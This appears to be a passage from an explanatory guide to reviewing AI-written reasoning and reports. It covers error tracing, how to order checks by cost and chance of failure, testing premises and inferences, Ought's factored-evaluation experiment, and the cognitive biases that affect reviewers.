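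Accumulated errors are hard for models to spot just by reading. Mukherjee and colleagues had models classify each step in wrong solutions to grade-school problems. When the models saw all the preceding text, Llama 3.1 70B recognised 12% of the accumulated errors and GPT-4o 13%. When the models first extracted each step's premises, the figures rose to 58% and 45%. In this second method, a program follows the links between steps and marks every otherwise correct step that rests on a faulty one, so the model doesn't have to notice accumulated errors itself. A person with a dependency graph can also follow the links and mark these steps by hand.

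### Tracing a visible mistake to its source

An early error can pass unnoticed until a later step makes it obvious. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model explains what damages the insulin-producing cells of a 10-year-old boy with recent-onset diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe the genes and immune cells involved in type 1 diabetes. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although furosemide is a drug and beta cells produce insulin. Graph of Verification, Fang and colleagues' method that checks each piece against earlier text, located the error at step 5. Wang and colleagues' method located it at step 2, which matches the labels.

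One method checks whether each step follows from what comes before and whether the next step can reasonably build on it. If a step passes the first test but fails the second, the method examines that step and the next in finer detail. It then shortlists up to five possible sources of the inconsistency, rewrites each one, and checks whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency.

Wang and colleagues tried this on 450 medical traces, half of which contained an inserted error. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, their method located 40% of the errors, compared with 28% for Graph of Verification, but it passed only 71% of the sound traces, compared with 82%. On grade-school mathematics, both methods located 68% of the errors with that model. The best evidence that distance matters comes from the pyramids of sums that Fang and colleagues had used. With two starting numbers, both methods scored at least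 98 out of 100 using Llama 3.3. With eight, where an error can pass through many more additions, Wang and colleagues' method scored 57 and Graph of Verification scored 47. Tracing errors back therefore seems to help more in longer chains, though it still often fails. The study tested only models, so it doesn't show how well people do this.

A reviewer can apply the same idea by working up the graph. When a step looks wrong, the reviewer checks the statements it rests on, then the ones those rest on, and stops at a wrong step whose own premises all hold. In the warehouse report, someone might notice that the planned vans can't carry the expected goods and add more vans. That would fix the van shortage but leave the forecast wrong, along with the transport costs and staffing.

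### An ordering rule for independent checks

If the reviewer can stop at the first failure, an exact rule gives the best order for checking. Suppose the warehouse recommendation needs all three of these premises, and the reviewer has roughly estimated how likely each is to fail and how long it takes to check.

| Check | Premise | Probability of failure | Minutes | Probability per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
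| A | Deliveries will stay low enough for the move to pay | 0.30 | 20 | 0.015 |
| B | The company can leave its current lease without a penalty | 0.05 | 40 | 0.00125 |
| C | The quoted rent is still on offer | 0.10 | 5 | 0.02 |

The rule is to do the checks in decreasing order of probability of failure divided by cost, which here gives C, A, B. The reviewer always spends 5 minutes on C, goes on to A only if C passes, and reaches B only if both pass. The average time is

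5 + 0.90 × 20 + 0.90 × 0.70 × 40 = 48.2 minutes.

The order B, A, C takes much longer:

40 + 0.95 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.70 × 5 = 62.3 minutes.

To prove the rule, take any two neighbouring checks, i and j, with failure probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and costs cᵢ and cⱼ. Let Q be the probability that the review gets as far as this pair. The average cost of the pair is

- Q[cᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)cⱼ] if i comes first,
- Q[cⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)cᵢ] if j comes first.

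The first minus the second is Q(pⱼcᵢ − pᵢcⱼ), so putting i first takes less effort on average whenever pᵢ/cᵢ is greater than pⱼ/cⱼ. Swapping the two doesn't affect the earlier checks. It doesn't affect the later ones either, because the reviewer reaches them only if both i and j pass, which is equally likely in either order. Any sequence that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Swapping such pairs until none remain produces the rule's order, and no swap raises the average effort.

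Mitten and Boothroyd in 1960 and Kadane in 1969 found this result independently, in different contexts (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021, *Time-critical testing and search problems*). A reviewer of an AI's report will usually have to guess the probabilities, but rough guesses are often good enough. Starting with A instead of C raises the average review time by only half a minute, to 48.7 minutes. Starting with the lease adds much more. If all three premises hold (a probability of about 0.60), the review takes 65 minutes in any order.

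The rule assumes that the outcomes are independent. If the forecast and the rent came from the same old file, confirming that the rent is still right would make the forecast more trustworthy, so the reviewer should re-estimate the remaining probabilities after each result. This is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee the best order. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that finding the best order for dependent outcomes is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of checks grows. However, a fast method can find an order whose average checking effort is at most four times the minimum.

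When one check has to come before another, the reviewer should rank the two together. Suppose the reviewer needs 30 minutes to get some customs records, with a 2% chance that they reveal a fatal problem straight away, and can then do a 5-minute check that has a 30% chance of failing. Together, the two tasks take 34.9 minutes on average and have a 0.314 chance of ending the review. That is a 0.009 chance per minute, so the pair should come before checking the lease. Ranked alone, getting the records would seem to belong last, at 0.0007 per minute.

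Checks can also miss failures. If the phone call about the rent catches only 60% of out-of-date quotes, its chance of ending the review is 0.06 rather than 0.10. Its ratio falls to 0.012, and check A moves ahead of it. Even if the call finds no problem, there is still about a 4% chance that the quoted rent is no longer available. Ünlüyurt describes ways to handle this doubt, including repeating a test and limiting the probability of a wrong verdict. False alarms are a different problem, because a check that rejects nearly everything ends reviews quickly and so scores well under the rule.

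According to *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical study of step-by-step checkers, accepting a wrong step is often worse than rejecting a right one. Later reasoning builds on an accepted mistake, whereas after a rejection the system can ask the model to try again. This is a reason to use slower, more reliable checks on premises that many later steps depend on.

### Finding the load-bearing premises

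A premise that is quite likely to be wrong may still not matter much. The load-bearing premises are those whose failure would overturn the conclusion. To look for them, a reviewer can remove one premise at a time and ask whether the conclusion still follows. If the premise is a number, the reviewer can vary it until the conclusion changes.

Suppose the new warehouse saves $240,000 a year in rent for five years, the move costs $200,000, and each of the 50,000 yearly deliveries costs $3 more. The company then gains 5 × ($240,000 − $150,000) − $200,000 = $250,000. The table shows how much each figure can change, with the others held fixed, before the gain disappears.

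| Premise | Report's figure | Break-even figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent saved per year | $240,000 | $190,000 | −21% |
| Extra cost per delivery | $3 | $4 | +33% |
| Deliveries per year | 50,000 | about 66,700 | +33% |
| Cost of moving | $200,000 | $450,000 | +125% |

Checking the cost of moving can wait, because that cost could double without changing the advice. The rent has the least room for error, but it may still be safer than the delivery forecast if it comes from a written quote. In the ordering rule, "failure" should mean an error large enough to overturn the conclusion. For check A, a delivery count other than 50,000 is a failure only if it exceeds about 66,700.

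Varying one premise at a time can miss problems that appear only when several change together. With 60,000 deliveries the company still gains $100,000, and with an extra cost of $3.50 per delivery it still gains $125,000, but if both happen, it loses $50,000. The reviewer should therefore also vary premises together when they could fail for the same reason, such as a busy year that increases both deliveries and drivers' pay.

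Removing premises can also miss errors in a similar way. If two separate arguments each support the conclusion, removing a premise from one never overturns the conclusion, even if both arguments are bad, so the reviewer has to test each argument separately. The order of checking also changes because one good argument would be enough. Ünlüyurt's rule for this case is to start with the argument that has the highest probability of passing divided by the effort needed to check it.

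Intelligence analysts have a procedure for this called the key assumptions check. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describe it as systematically stating and questioning the assumptions behind an analyst's reasoning. An online guide, *Key Assumptions Check*, gives steps that it credits to Beebe and Pherson (2015). A group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions on a whiteboard, criticises them, sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and then refines the list. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), a CIA manager named MacEachin similarly urged analysts to spell out their "linchpins", the assumptions underlying an argument.

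Another guide with the same title, *Key Assumptions Check*, applies the technique to the search for the Washington sniper. The working profile was a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. The guide rates each part of the profile separately and notes that the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper was a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The example shows how the method divides up a profile, but it was worked out in hindsight, so it doesn't show that the check would have helped the police.

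There is very little evidence that the technique works. Artner and colleagues interviewed people across the US intelligence agencies in 2014 and found that none routinely measured how such techniques affected the quality of analysis. The few relevant experiments they found had mixed results and concerned other techniques. For example, appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. Artner and colleagues also did a small review of intelligence publications. Those that used structured techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes, but the review didn't test whether the techniques caused this or whether the judgements were more accurate.

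Small details of a technique can affect its results. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, with 161 people. They found less confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) when a table had hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, the reverse of the usual layout. A reviewer might still reasonably spend twenty minutes listing a report's assumptions, because it takes little effort, but shouldn't treat a completed list as evidence that the report is sound.

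### When to start somewhere else

Testing the conclusion directly, when possible, is often the best first check. For example, substituting a claimed solution back into an equation takes seconds. If the test fails, the reviewer knows there is an error and only has to find it. Agnetis and colleagues show that a similar rule applies when exactly one premise is at fault. The reviewer divides each premise's probability of being at fault by the effort needed to check it, and starts with the highest ratio. If all the other premises pass, the last one must be at fault and needs no check.

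A conclusion that passes the test may still have a faulty argument behind it. Among model-written solutions with the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to the hardest competition problems. Faulty steps don't matter to someone who only needs the answer, but they do to someone who plans to reuse the reasoning on another problem.

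A general claim may have a quick counterexample, and a reader may find it sooner by testing a case that looks likely to break the claim than by trying cases in order. Suppose a model offers a three-page proof that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tries small values in order could be misled. But when n is 41, every term is a multiple of 41 and the total is 41 × 43, so the proof must contain an error.

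Finally, a report's conclusion may depend mostly on a late step. Suppose a report spends 30 pages showing that towns with more cycle lanes have fewer heart attacks, then concludes that building cycle lanes would prevent heart attacks. The conclusion could be wrong even if every figure is right, because richer towns may have both more cycle lanes and healthier residents. A reviewer can question that last inference in a few minutes, whereas checking the figures could take days. If the report doesn't rule out wealth as the explanation, the reviewer can send it back without checking the 30 pages.

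## Checking one premise or inference and combining the results

How a reviewer checks a claim depends on whether it is a premise or the result of an inference. Checking a premise usually means consulting a source, because the premise has to be factually true. An inference has to follow from the statements it rests on, and the reviewer can often judge that from the text alone. Some automatic systems divide the work in the same way. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes one that sorts the steps of a reasoning trace by role and links them to their premises. The system then compares factual claims with outside evidence and translates inferences into formal constraints that a solver can test.

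### Checking a premise

Suppose a model writes a report recommending that a town lower the speed limit on its residential streets from 30 to 20 miles per hour. The report has several kinds of premises, and each kind needs its own check.

| Kind | Premise in the report | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | The neighbouring town lowered its limit in 2022 | The council's records |
| Measurement | Average speeds there then fell by 4 mph | Where, when and how someone measured them |
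| Definition | A "serious" injury is one that needs hospital treatment | Whether the report and its sources all use the word this way |
| Forecast | Traffic will grow by 2% a year | The assumptions, and how well similar forecasts have done |
| Value judgement | Preventing one serious injury a year justifies the delay to drivers | Whether the people who have to decide agree |

Sorting the premises by type before checking them avoids some wasted effort. No source can settle a value judgement, even if the model cites one, and nobody can confirm a forecast until the outcome is known.

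To check a fact or a measurement, the reviewer opens the source and checks that it contains the claim, then checks that the claim applies to the case at hand. Suppose the neighbouring town's traffic survey shows a drop of 4 mph, but from an average of 31 mph, whereas drivers in this town already average 22. The premise is accurate, but it is poor evidence that speeds here would fall by as much. Someone who read only the sentence the model quoted would miss this. If the reviewer can't get the source, they should mark the premise as unchecked rather than passed.

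Sources also rely on other sources. An editor told Greiffenhagen about a doctoral student whose supervisor saw that the student's main result couldn't be true. The student had checked all his own computations, but he had relied on someone else's published paper, which contained a mistake. According to the editors, people usually find such mistakes when they try to use a result or prove it another way. A source that many people have built on is therefore somewhat safer than one that nobody has used, though people can also copy a figure many times without testing it.

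### Checking an inference

To check an inference, the reviewer looks only at the new statement and the ones it cites, and searches for a case in which the cited statements are true and the new one is false, as in the test for hidden premises. In mathematics, one such case is enough to reject the inference. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock showed people a nine-line proof with one false line, which claims that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because it leaves a remainder of 1 but its only prime factor, 3, does not. The rest of the proof is logically in order. All the mathematicians in the study rejected the proof, but only 55% of the undergraduates did.

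In a report or a recommendation, the reviewer can nearly always imagine a case in which the conclusion fails, so the reviewer needs to judge how likely that case is. If injuries in the neighbouring town fell by a third after the speed limit changed, the new limit may have been the cause. But the council may also have rebuilt a dangerous junction that year, which the reviewer can check.

Where possible, the reviewer should work out the result before reading the model's version. A two-mile trip takes 4 minutes at 30 mph and 6 minutes at 20 mph, so the lower speed limit adds at most 2 minutes. A reviewer who has done this calculation will notice if the report gives the delay as 1 minute, but one who reads the report first may find that figure plausible and move on. Working out the result takes longer than reading it, so it makes most sense for inferences that the conclusion depends on. *Beyond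 Answer Voting* (2026) applies a similar rule to an AI checker. When two of a model's attempts at a problem differ on a step, the checker gets only the original problem and the disputed claims, and has to write its own derivation. Its instructions also forbid it to invent an error to reach a clear verdict, which is good advice for human reviewers too.

### How mathematicians check a step

The best evidence on how experts check inferences comes from studies of mathematicians reading proofs. In *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight mathematicians, none of whom specialised in number theory, to think aloud as they judged up to eight arguments about whole numbers. Weber presented four of the arguments as students' work and the rest as journal submissions.

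Seven of the mathematicians first identified the kind of proof and checked whether it started from the right assumptions. One argument was meant to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too, but its second line already assumed that n was a multiple of 3. The mathematicians rejected it without going through the rest.

They then went line by line. Weber counted 225 occasions on which someone read a statement that could be right or wrong. On 122 of them the mathematician accepted it at once without comment. They rejected the statement on 20 occasions and couldn't decide on 6. On the remaining 77 the mathematician hesitated and then found a reason to accept it:

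| Reason for accepting the statement | Occasions |
|---|---|
| A proof of the step | 15 |
| An informal argument from the properties of the numbers | 33 |
| Examples | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

Two mathematicians accepted, on very different grounds, the statement that a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 is never a perfect square. One squared a general odd number, 2k + 1, and got 4(k² + k) + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1. The other looked at 25, 36, 49 and 64, noticed that the remainders were always 0 or 1, tried 24², and was satisfied. On six occasions, a mathematician accepted a statement after searching for a counterexample and finding none, and on two occasions a single example was enough.

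None of them would have accepted a new theorem on such grounds. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn the examples into a proof, or may only have wanted to be fairly confident before reading on. The formula n² + n + 41 shows the risk, because it gives only primes for many values of n before it fails. A reviewer who accepts a step because no counterexample turned up should record that reason, so that others don't mistake it for a proof.

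Inglis and Alcock recorded eye movements instead, because thinking aloud may change how people read, and people may describe their own methods wrongly. In their 2012 study, 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University read six short proofs on a screen and judged whether each was valid. The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took. The students spent 55% of their time looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians spent more of their time on the words, which contain most of the logic.

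The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for the students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock suspected that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason that connects a line to the one before it. To test this, they counted how often people looked at a line of the nine-line proof, went back to the line before, and then returned. The mathematicians did this 14.9 times more where a step needed an unstated reason than where it didn't, and the students 5.0 times more. The comparison is rough, because only two of the eight steps didn't need such a reason, and eye movements don't reveal what someone is thinking. But the result fits the idea that experts put more work into finding hidden premises.

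Eye-movement recordings contradict what some mathematicians say about skimming proofs. Several of Weber's participants said that they read quickly through a proof for the general picture before going back for the details. In the eye-tracking study, however, mathematicians spent on average half their reading time before first looking at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scanned a proof first, but her eye movements showed that she hadn't. Six years later, Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, recorded experts reading whole research papers and again found no evidence of skimming. Greiffenhagen's account of how referees find the key places in a paper is also based on what people said they do, rather than on observation. It may still be accurate, since going straight to page 37 isn't the same as skimming.

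### When experts disagree about a step

In the 2012 study, the mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs with clear mistakes but disagreed about the other three. Five of the 12 rejected a proof that earlier researchers had called "The Real Thing", and the group split six to six on another. Some complained about the order of the steps. Others objected that the proof with the six-to-six vote didn't make clear which definitions of the exponential function and the logarithm it started from.

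Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 mathematicians to judge a single proof from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted the proof usually kept their verdict even after reading a reason others had given for rejecting it, which suggests they hadn't simply overlooked a flaw. The researchers concluded that mathematicians have no single standard of validity.

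That conclusion probably goes too far. Giaquinto (2016), in *Mathematical proof*, argues that the data don't rule out an objective standard. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments of different kinds. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer and 39% accepted one that consisted of a picture, but more than 98% agreed about each of the other three, accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and rejecting an argument from examples. Experts therefore seem to usually agree about ordinary proofs, but to disagree about unusual methods and about how much a writer may leave out.

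In Weber's 2008 study, eight mathematicians judged an argument in which a student went straight from n × n = 3x to the statement that 3 divides n. All eight saw that the step holds because 3 is prime, which the student hadn't mentioned. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one wouldn't decide without knowing what the class had already proved. They agreed about the mathematics but not about whether the student was entitled to use that fact. Such cases need a third verdict besides "valid" and "invalid". A reviewer can write "holds if we allow this hidden premise" and state the premise, so that a colleague with a stricter standard can see where they differ.

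Readers also apply different standards depending on who they think wrote the argument. Six of Weber's eight participants said they would check a student's proof differently from a mathematician's. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, gave nine mathematicians six arguments and varied the named author, and the mathematicians judged identical arguments differently. It isn't obvious whether a reader would treat a model more like a student or a colleague, so a team reviewing AI-written work should agree beforehand on which steps need a written justification.

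### Giving each part to a different person

If an argument is too long for one person to check, several people could each check a part. The research organisation Ought proposed a strict version of this called factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step. Ought hoped that people who knew nothing about a subject could eventually check experts' arguments in it.

Ought (2020) tested the idea on claims about film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether it was true or not, with a few supporting claims and a quotation or two for each. Another expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, for example how likely the main claim was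 to be true if all the supporting claims were. Ought counted an argument as good only if every step passed. The judges made 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

Judges who saw only the main claim were guessing, and their median estimate that it was true was 50%. When judges saw the supporting claims and quotations, Ought's best scoring rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and few other rules did well. Judges disagreed so widely about the same step that the outcome depended heavily on whose estimate counted. The best rule in effect let the most sceptical judge of any step reject the whole argument. A more ordinary rule, which required about three quarters of the judges to think each step more likely true than not, accepted 9 of the false claims and rejected 12 of the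 true ones. Judges also leaned towards belief, with average estimates above 50% on most steps even when the claim was false.

The experiment used 49 short arguments and a rule fitted afterwards, so it shows at most that judging steps separately can pick up some bad arguments. Ought called the method brittle, and models soon replaced the people judging the steps. In Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, part of a programming tutorial, a language model judges each step of a solution. Mukherjee and colleagues gave a model only the premises of the step it was checking, and found that better premises hardly helped. GPT-4o classified 79% of the steps in grade-school problems correctly with premises from the answer key, about the same as with premises it had found itself, so its remaining mistakes were mostly in judging the steps. It did much better on solutions with planted errors (87%) than on solutions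 that a model had got wrong by itself (65%), which is a reason to doubt any checker tested only on planted errors. In *SAFE* (2026), a second model compares each step with the evidence before the first model writes the next one, and explains how to repair a bad step, so that later steps don't build on it.

### Multiplying and adding the chances

Ought's tutorial also shows how to combine the results for separate steps, and how easily people can misread the total. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution has four steps: she bakes 8 dozen, that makes 96 cookies, each person gets 96/16 = 6, and so the answer is 6. For each step, the model estimated the probability that it was right if the earlier steps were right. The estimates were 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, and their product is

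0.76 × 0.57 × 0.51 × 0.83 = 0.18.

Yet every step is right, and so is the answer. The total is low partly because the model was far too unsure about simple arithmetic. But even with good estimates, the product would give only the chance that every step is right, and a conclusion can be true even when a step is wrong. If the answer would still be right in half of the cases where some step is wrong, its probability is 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59. For a deductive argument, the product is therefore a minimum for the probability of the conclusion. The reviewer can often raise that probability by testing the answer directly, here by checking that 16 × 6 = 96.

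Multiplying is correct for Ought's numbers because each one already assumes that the earlier steps are right. If the reviewer has instead estimated each step separately, multiplying also requires the errors to be independent, and in real arguments they seldom are. A simple bound avoids this assumption. If eᵢ is the chance that step i is wrong, then

chance that at least one step is wrong ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

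To see why, take 1,000 arguments of 20 steps each, and suppose that each step is wrong in 10 of the arguments. That makes 200 wrong steps. If they all fall in different arguments, 200 arguments contain an error. If some fall in the same argument, fewer do. So at least 800 of the 1,000 arguments are free of errors, however the errors cluster. For one argument of 20 steps at 0.99, this gives:

| Assumption about the errors | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
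|---|---|
| None (the bound) | at least 0.80 |
| Independent | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 |
| Always occur together | 0.99 |

The bound is close to the product when the individual chances of error are small, but it is useless when they add up to 1 or more. Ought's four steps, for example, have chances of error of 0.24, 0.43, 0.49 and 0.17, which add up to 1.33.

Both calculations are sensitive to small differences in the estimates. With 20 independent steps at 0.95 instead of 0.99, the chance that all are right falls from 0.82 to 0.36, and few reviewers could say which figure a step deserves. Accepting an argument because every step passes a threshold is even riskier. If each of the 20 steps is 90% likely to be right, all of them pass a 90% threshold, but the chance that the argument has no errors is only 0.12. The estimates are more useful for showing where the doubt is. Suppose the conclusion depends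 on 40 independent steps, and the reviewer has checked 12 and puts each of those at 0.995, but puts each of the 28 unchecked steps at 0.97. The probability that every checked step is right is 0.94, compared with 0.43 for the unchecked steps, so rechecking the 12 would gain very little.

This applies only to steps that the conclusion needs. If two separate arguments each support the conclusion, one sound argument is enough, so it would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities of all their steps together. If each argument has a 0.6 chance of being sound and they share no premises, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84.

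### Errors that appear only in the whole

An argument can be wrong even if every part of it passes its check and nobody meant to deceive. A common cause is a word that changes meaning between steps. Suppose the town's police count any injury that needs hospital treatment as serious, and record 40 a year. In a study of costs, "serious" means permanently disabling, and the estimated cost is $500,000 per injury. In the speed-limit report, the two figures are multiplied to give a cost to the town of $20 million a year for serious injuries. One checker finds the 40 in the police records, another finds the $500,000 in the study, and a third confirms the multiplication. The mistake is easy to see only when someone replaces "serious" with its definition in each place, which shows that a count of hospital patients has been multiplied by the cost of a permanent disability.

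Ought's judges had the same difficulty with quotations. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers but meant immature adults. Other remarks in the review made this fairly clear, including one that a character was a college graduate, but they were scattered through the text and the judges saw only short extracts.

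Evidence that the writer has left out is even harder to notice. Ought reviewed the 9 false claims that its more ordinary rule had accepted and found that in 8 of them the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One of these claims was that a critic was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the critic was excited to see it spread, but the critic was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could answer only with quotations, which can't show that something is missing. Similarly, every sentence in the speed-limit report could be accurate even if it described the one neighbouring town where injuries fell and left out three where they didn't. To catch this, someone has to know the whole argument, list the evidence that ought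 to exist if the conclusion is right, and look for it outside the report.

Finally, several premises may share one faulty source. Suppose the report cites a newspaper, a charity and a government briefing, and all three state that 20 mph limits cut injuries by 40%. If each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or less than 1%. If all three took the figure from the same small trial, the chance is still 20%. If a separate checker handles each citation, each would find the figure in the cited document and pass it. The reviewer has to trace each citation back to the people who collected the data and, in the dependency graph, link premises with the same origin to a single statement.

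## Why people accept fluent and believable arguments

Every method of checking a premise or an inference ends with a person deciding whether it passes. Psychologists have long studied such decisions and have found several influences on them that have little to do with whether a claim is true. Their experiments mostly used trivia, short logic puzzles and pictures, so applying the results to a 40-page AI-written report takes some guesswork. A few of the best-known effects were also smaller or absent when other researchers repeated the experiments.

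### Text that is easy to read

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read, and people can mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that stood out from the white background and some in fainter ones. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as if they were guessing, and the clearer ones more often.

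The effect of legibility on whether people judge a statement true was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be reliable. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) varied the contrast between text and background in two online studies. People read the high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to call them true. Legible text is therefore probably not a major reason people accept AI-written arguments.

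Text is also easier to understand when its argument is coherent and logically valid, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes. Ease of reading is therefore some evidence of good reasoning, but only weak evidence when a model wrote the text. It probably does the most harm when reviewers are choosing what to check. Reviewers who read straight through and stop at whatever sounds odd will miss errors in well-written passages. They can avoid this by choosing steps from the dependency graph before reading closely.

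If people reason carelessly because a text is easy to read, making it harder to read might help. In a 2007 study whose result bestselling books later reported, Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this with three mathematics problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the answer is 5 cents. Twenty Princeton students who read the problems in ordinary type solved 1.90 of them on average, and twenty who read them in small, faint type solved 2.45.

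Later experiments did not confirm that hard-to-read type helps people solve problems. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering 7,367 people. Participants averaged 1.43 correct answers with ordinary type and 1.42 with hard-to-read type. The original difference had come entirely from one problem, which only 4 of the 20 students with ordinary type had solved. Half of another 300 Princeton students solved it, so those 20 were probably an unusually weak group. Hard-to-read type slowed people down, from about 50 seconds to 53, but Meyer and colleagues found little sign that participants spent the extra time reasoning.

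The same idea failed with logic puzzles. *Many Labs 2*, which repeated 28 published findings with thousands of people, tested the claim that hard-to-read type helps people judge simple logical arguments. According to FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the original effect was 0.64 standard deviations and the new one was −0.03. *Demotivated, but still attentive*, a 2025 study of reading, found that hard-to-read type lowered readers' motivation without improving their comprehension. Calculating something would be a better way for reviewers to slow down and think than changing the font.

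### Claims that a report repeats

A long report typically states its main finding in the summary, the body and the conclusion. Repetition alone makes a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of repeated opinions, describes an early experiment in which Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge true and false statements, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the same people judged a mixture of old and new statements. They rated the old ones as more valid, whether or not those were true.

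The effect of repetition has held up much better than the effect of colour. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to be missing from the literature, it found an effect of 0.37 standard deviations, though this varied a great deal between studies. Most experiments repeat a statement only a few times, but *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* tested up to 27 repetitions and found that people kept rating statements as truer as repetitions increased.

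Expert reviewers may also be swayed by fluency. In 2015, Fazio and colleagues found that people tended to rely on ease of processing even when they had the knowledge to judge a statement properly. They tested statements that most people know to be true or false, such as that the Pacific is the largest ocean, and statements that few people know about, such as the false claim that Billy the Kid's last name was Garrett. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models*, which re-analyses one of their experiments, describes 39 people judging 176 statements, half of which they had already seen.

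Ye and colleagues note that repetition doesn't reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable, so knowledge may still protect people from absurd claims. But most false premises in a competent model's report will be plausible. In the warehouse report that assumed 50,000 deliveries a year, the reviewer might see that number five times before reaching the appendix that explains it. By then it feels like an established fact, and the reviewer may not check it.

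The reviewer can protect against this by judging each premise when it first appears. Researchers have asked people to rate a statement's accuracy at first sight to reduce or remove the effect, and Ye and colleagues found that the task people do at that point influences how much repetition matters later. Marking a premise "unchecked" on first reading takes a few seconds. The dependency graph also helps because a claim repeated five times in the report appears only once in the graph.

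### Conclusions that people already believe

People accept an argument more readily when they believe its conclusion, even when the logic is the same. This is called belief bias. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports the standard experiments on it. The participants, all students, read short passages containing two premises. One passage said that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious. Participants had to assume this was true and say whether it follows that some highly trained dogs aren't police dogs.

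The conclusion doesn't follow, because every highly trained dog might work for the police, alongside some badly trained police dogs that bite. But it is obviously true in real life. The premises do imply that some police dogs aren't highly trained, which people find harder to believe. The researchers swapped the terms around to produce valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table shows how many people said that each kind of conclusion followed.

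| Argument | First experiment (24 people) | Second (64) | Third (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not the argument was valid. Stronger instructions hardly helped. In the third experiment, the researchers stressed that people should answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage, but two thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. A reviewer would count these as false acceptances, but false rejections of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions may be the larger part of the bias. When some of the same researchers later added neutral conclusions, only the acceptance rate for unbelievable conclusions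 differed significantly from the neutral rate. People seem to accept many bad arguments by default and become stricter when they find the conclusion unbelievable.

In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues give two explanations for why an argument's validity affects people's judgments less when its conclusion is believable. The first, called selective scrutiny, is that people look at the conclusion first and reason about the argument only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The second is that people do reason but misunderstand what "follows" means, and fall back on their beliefs when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out.

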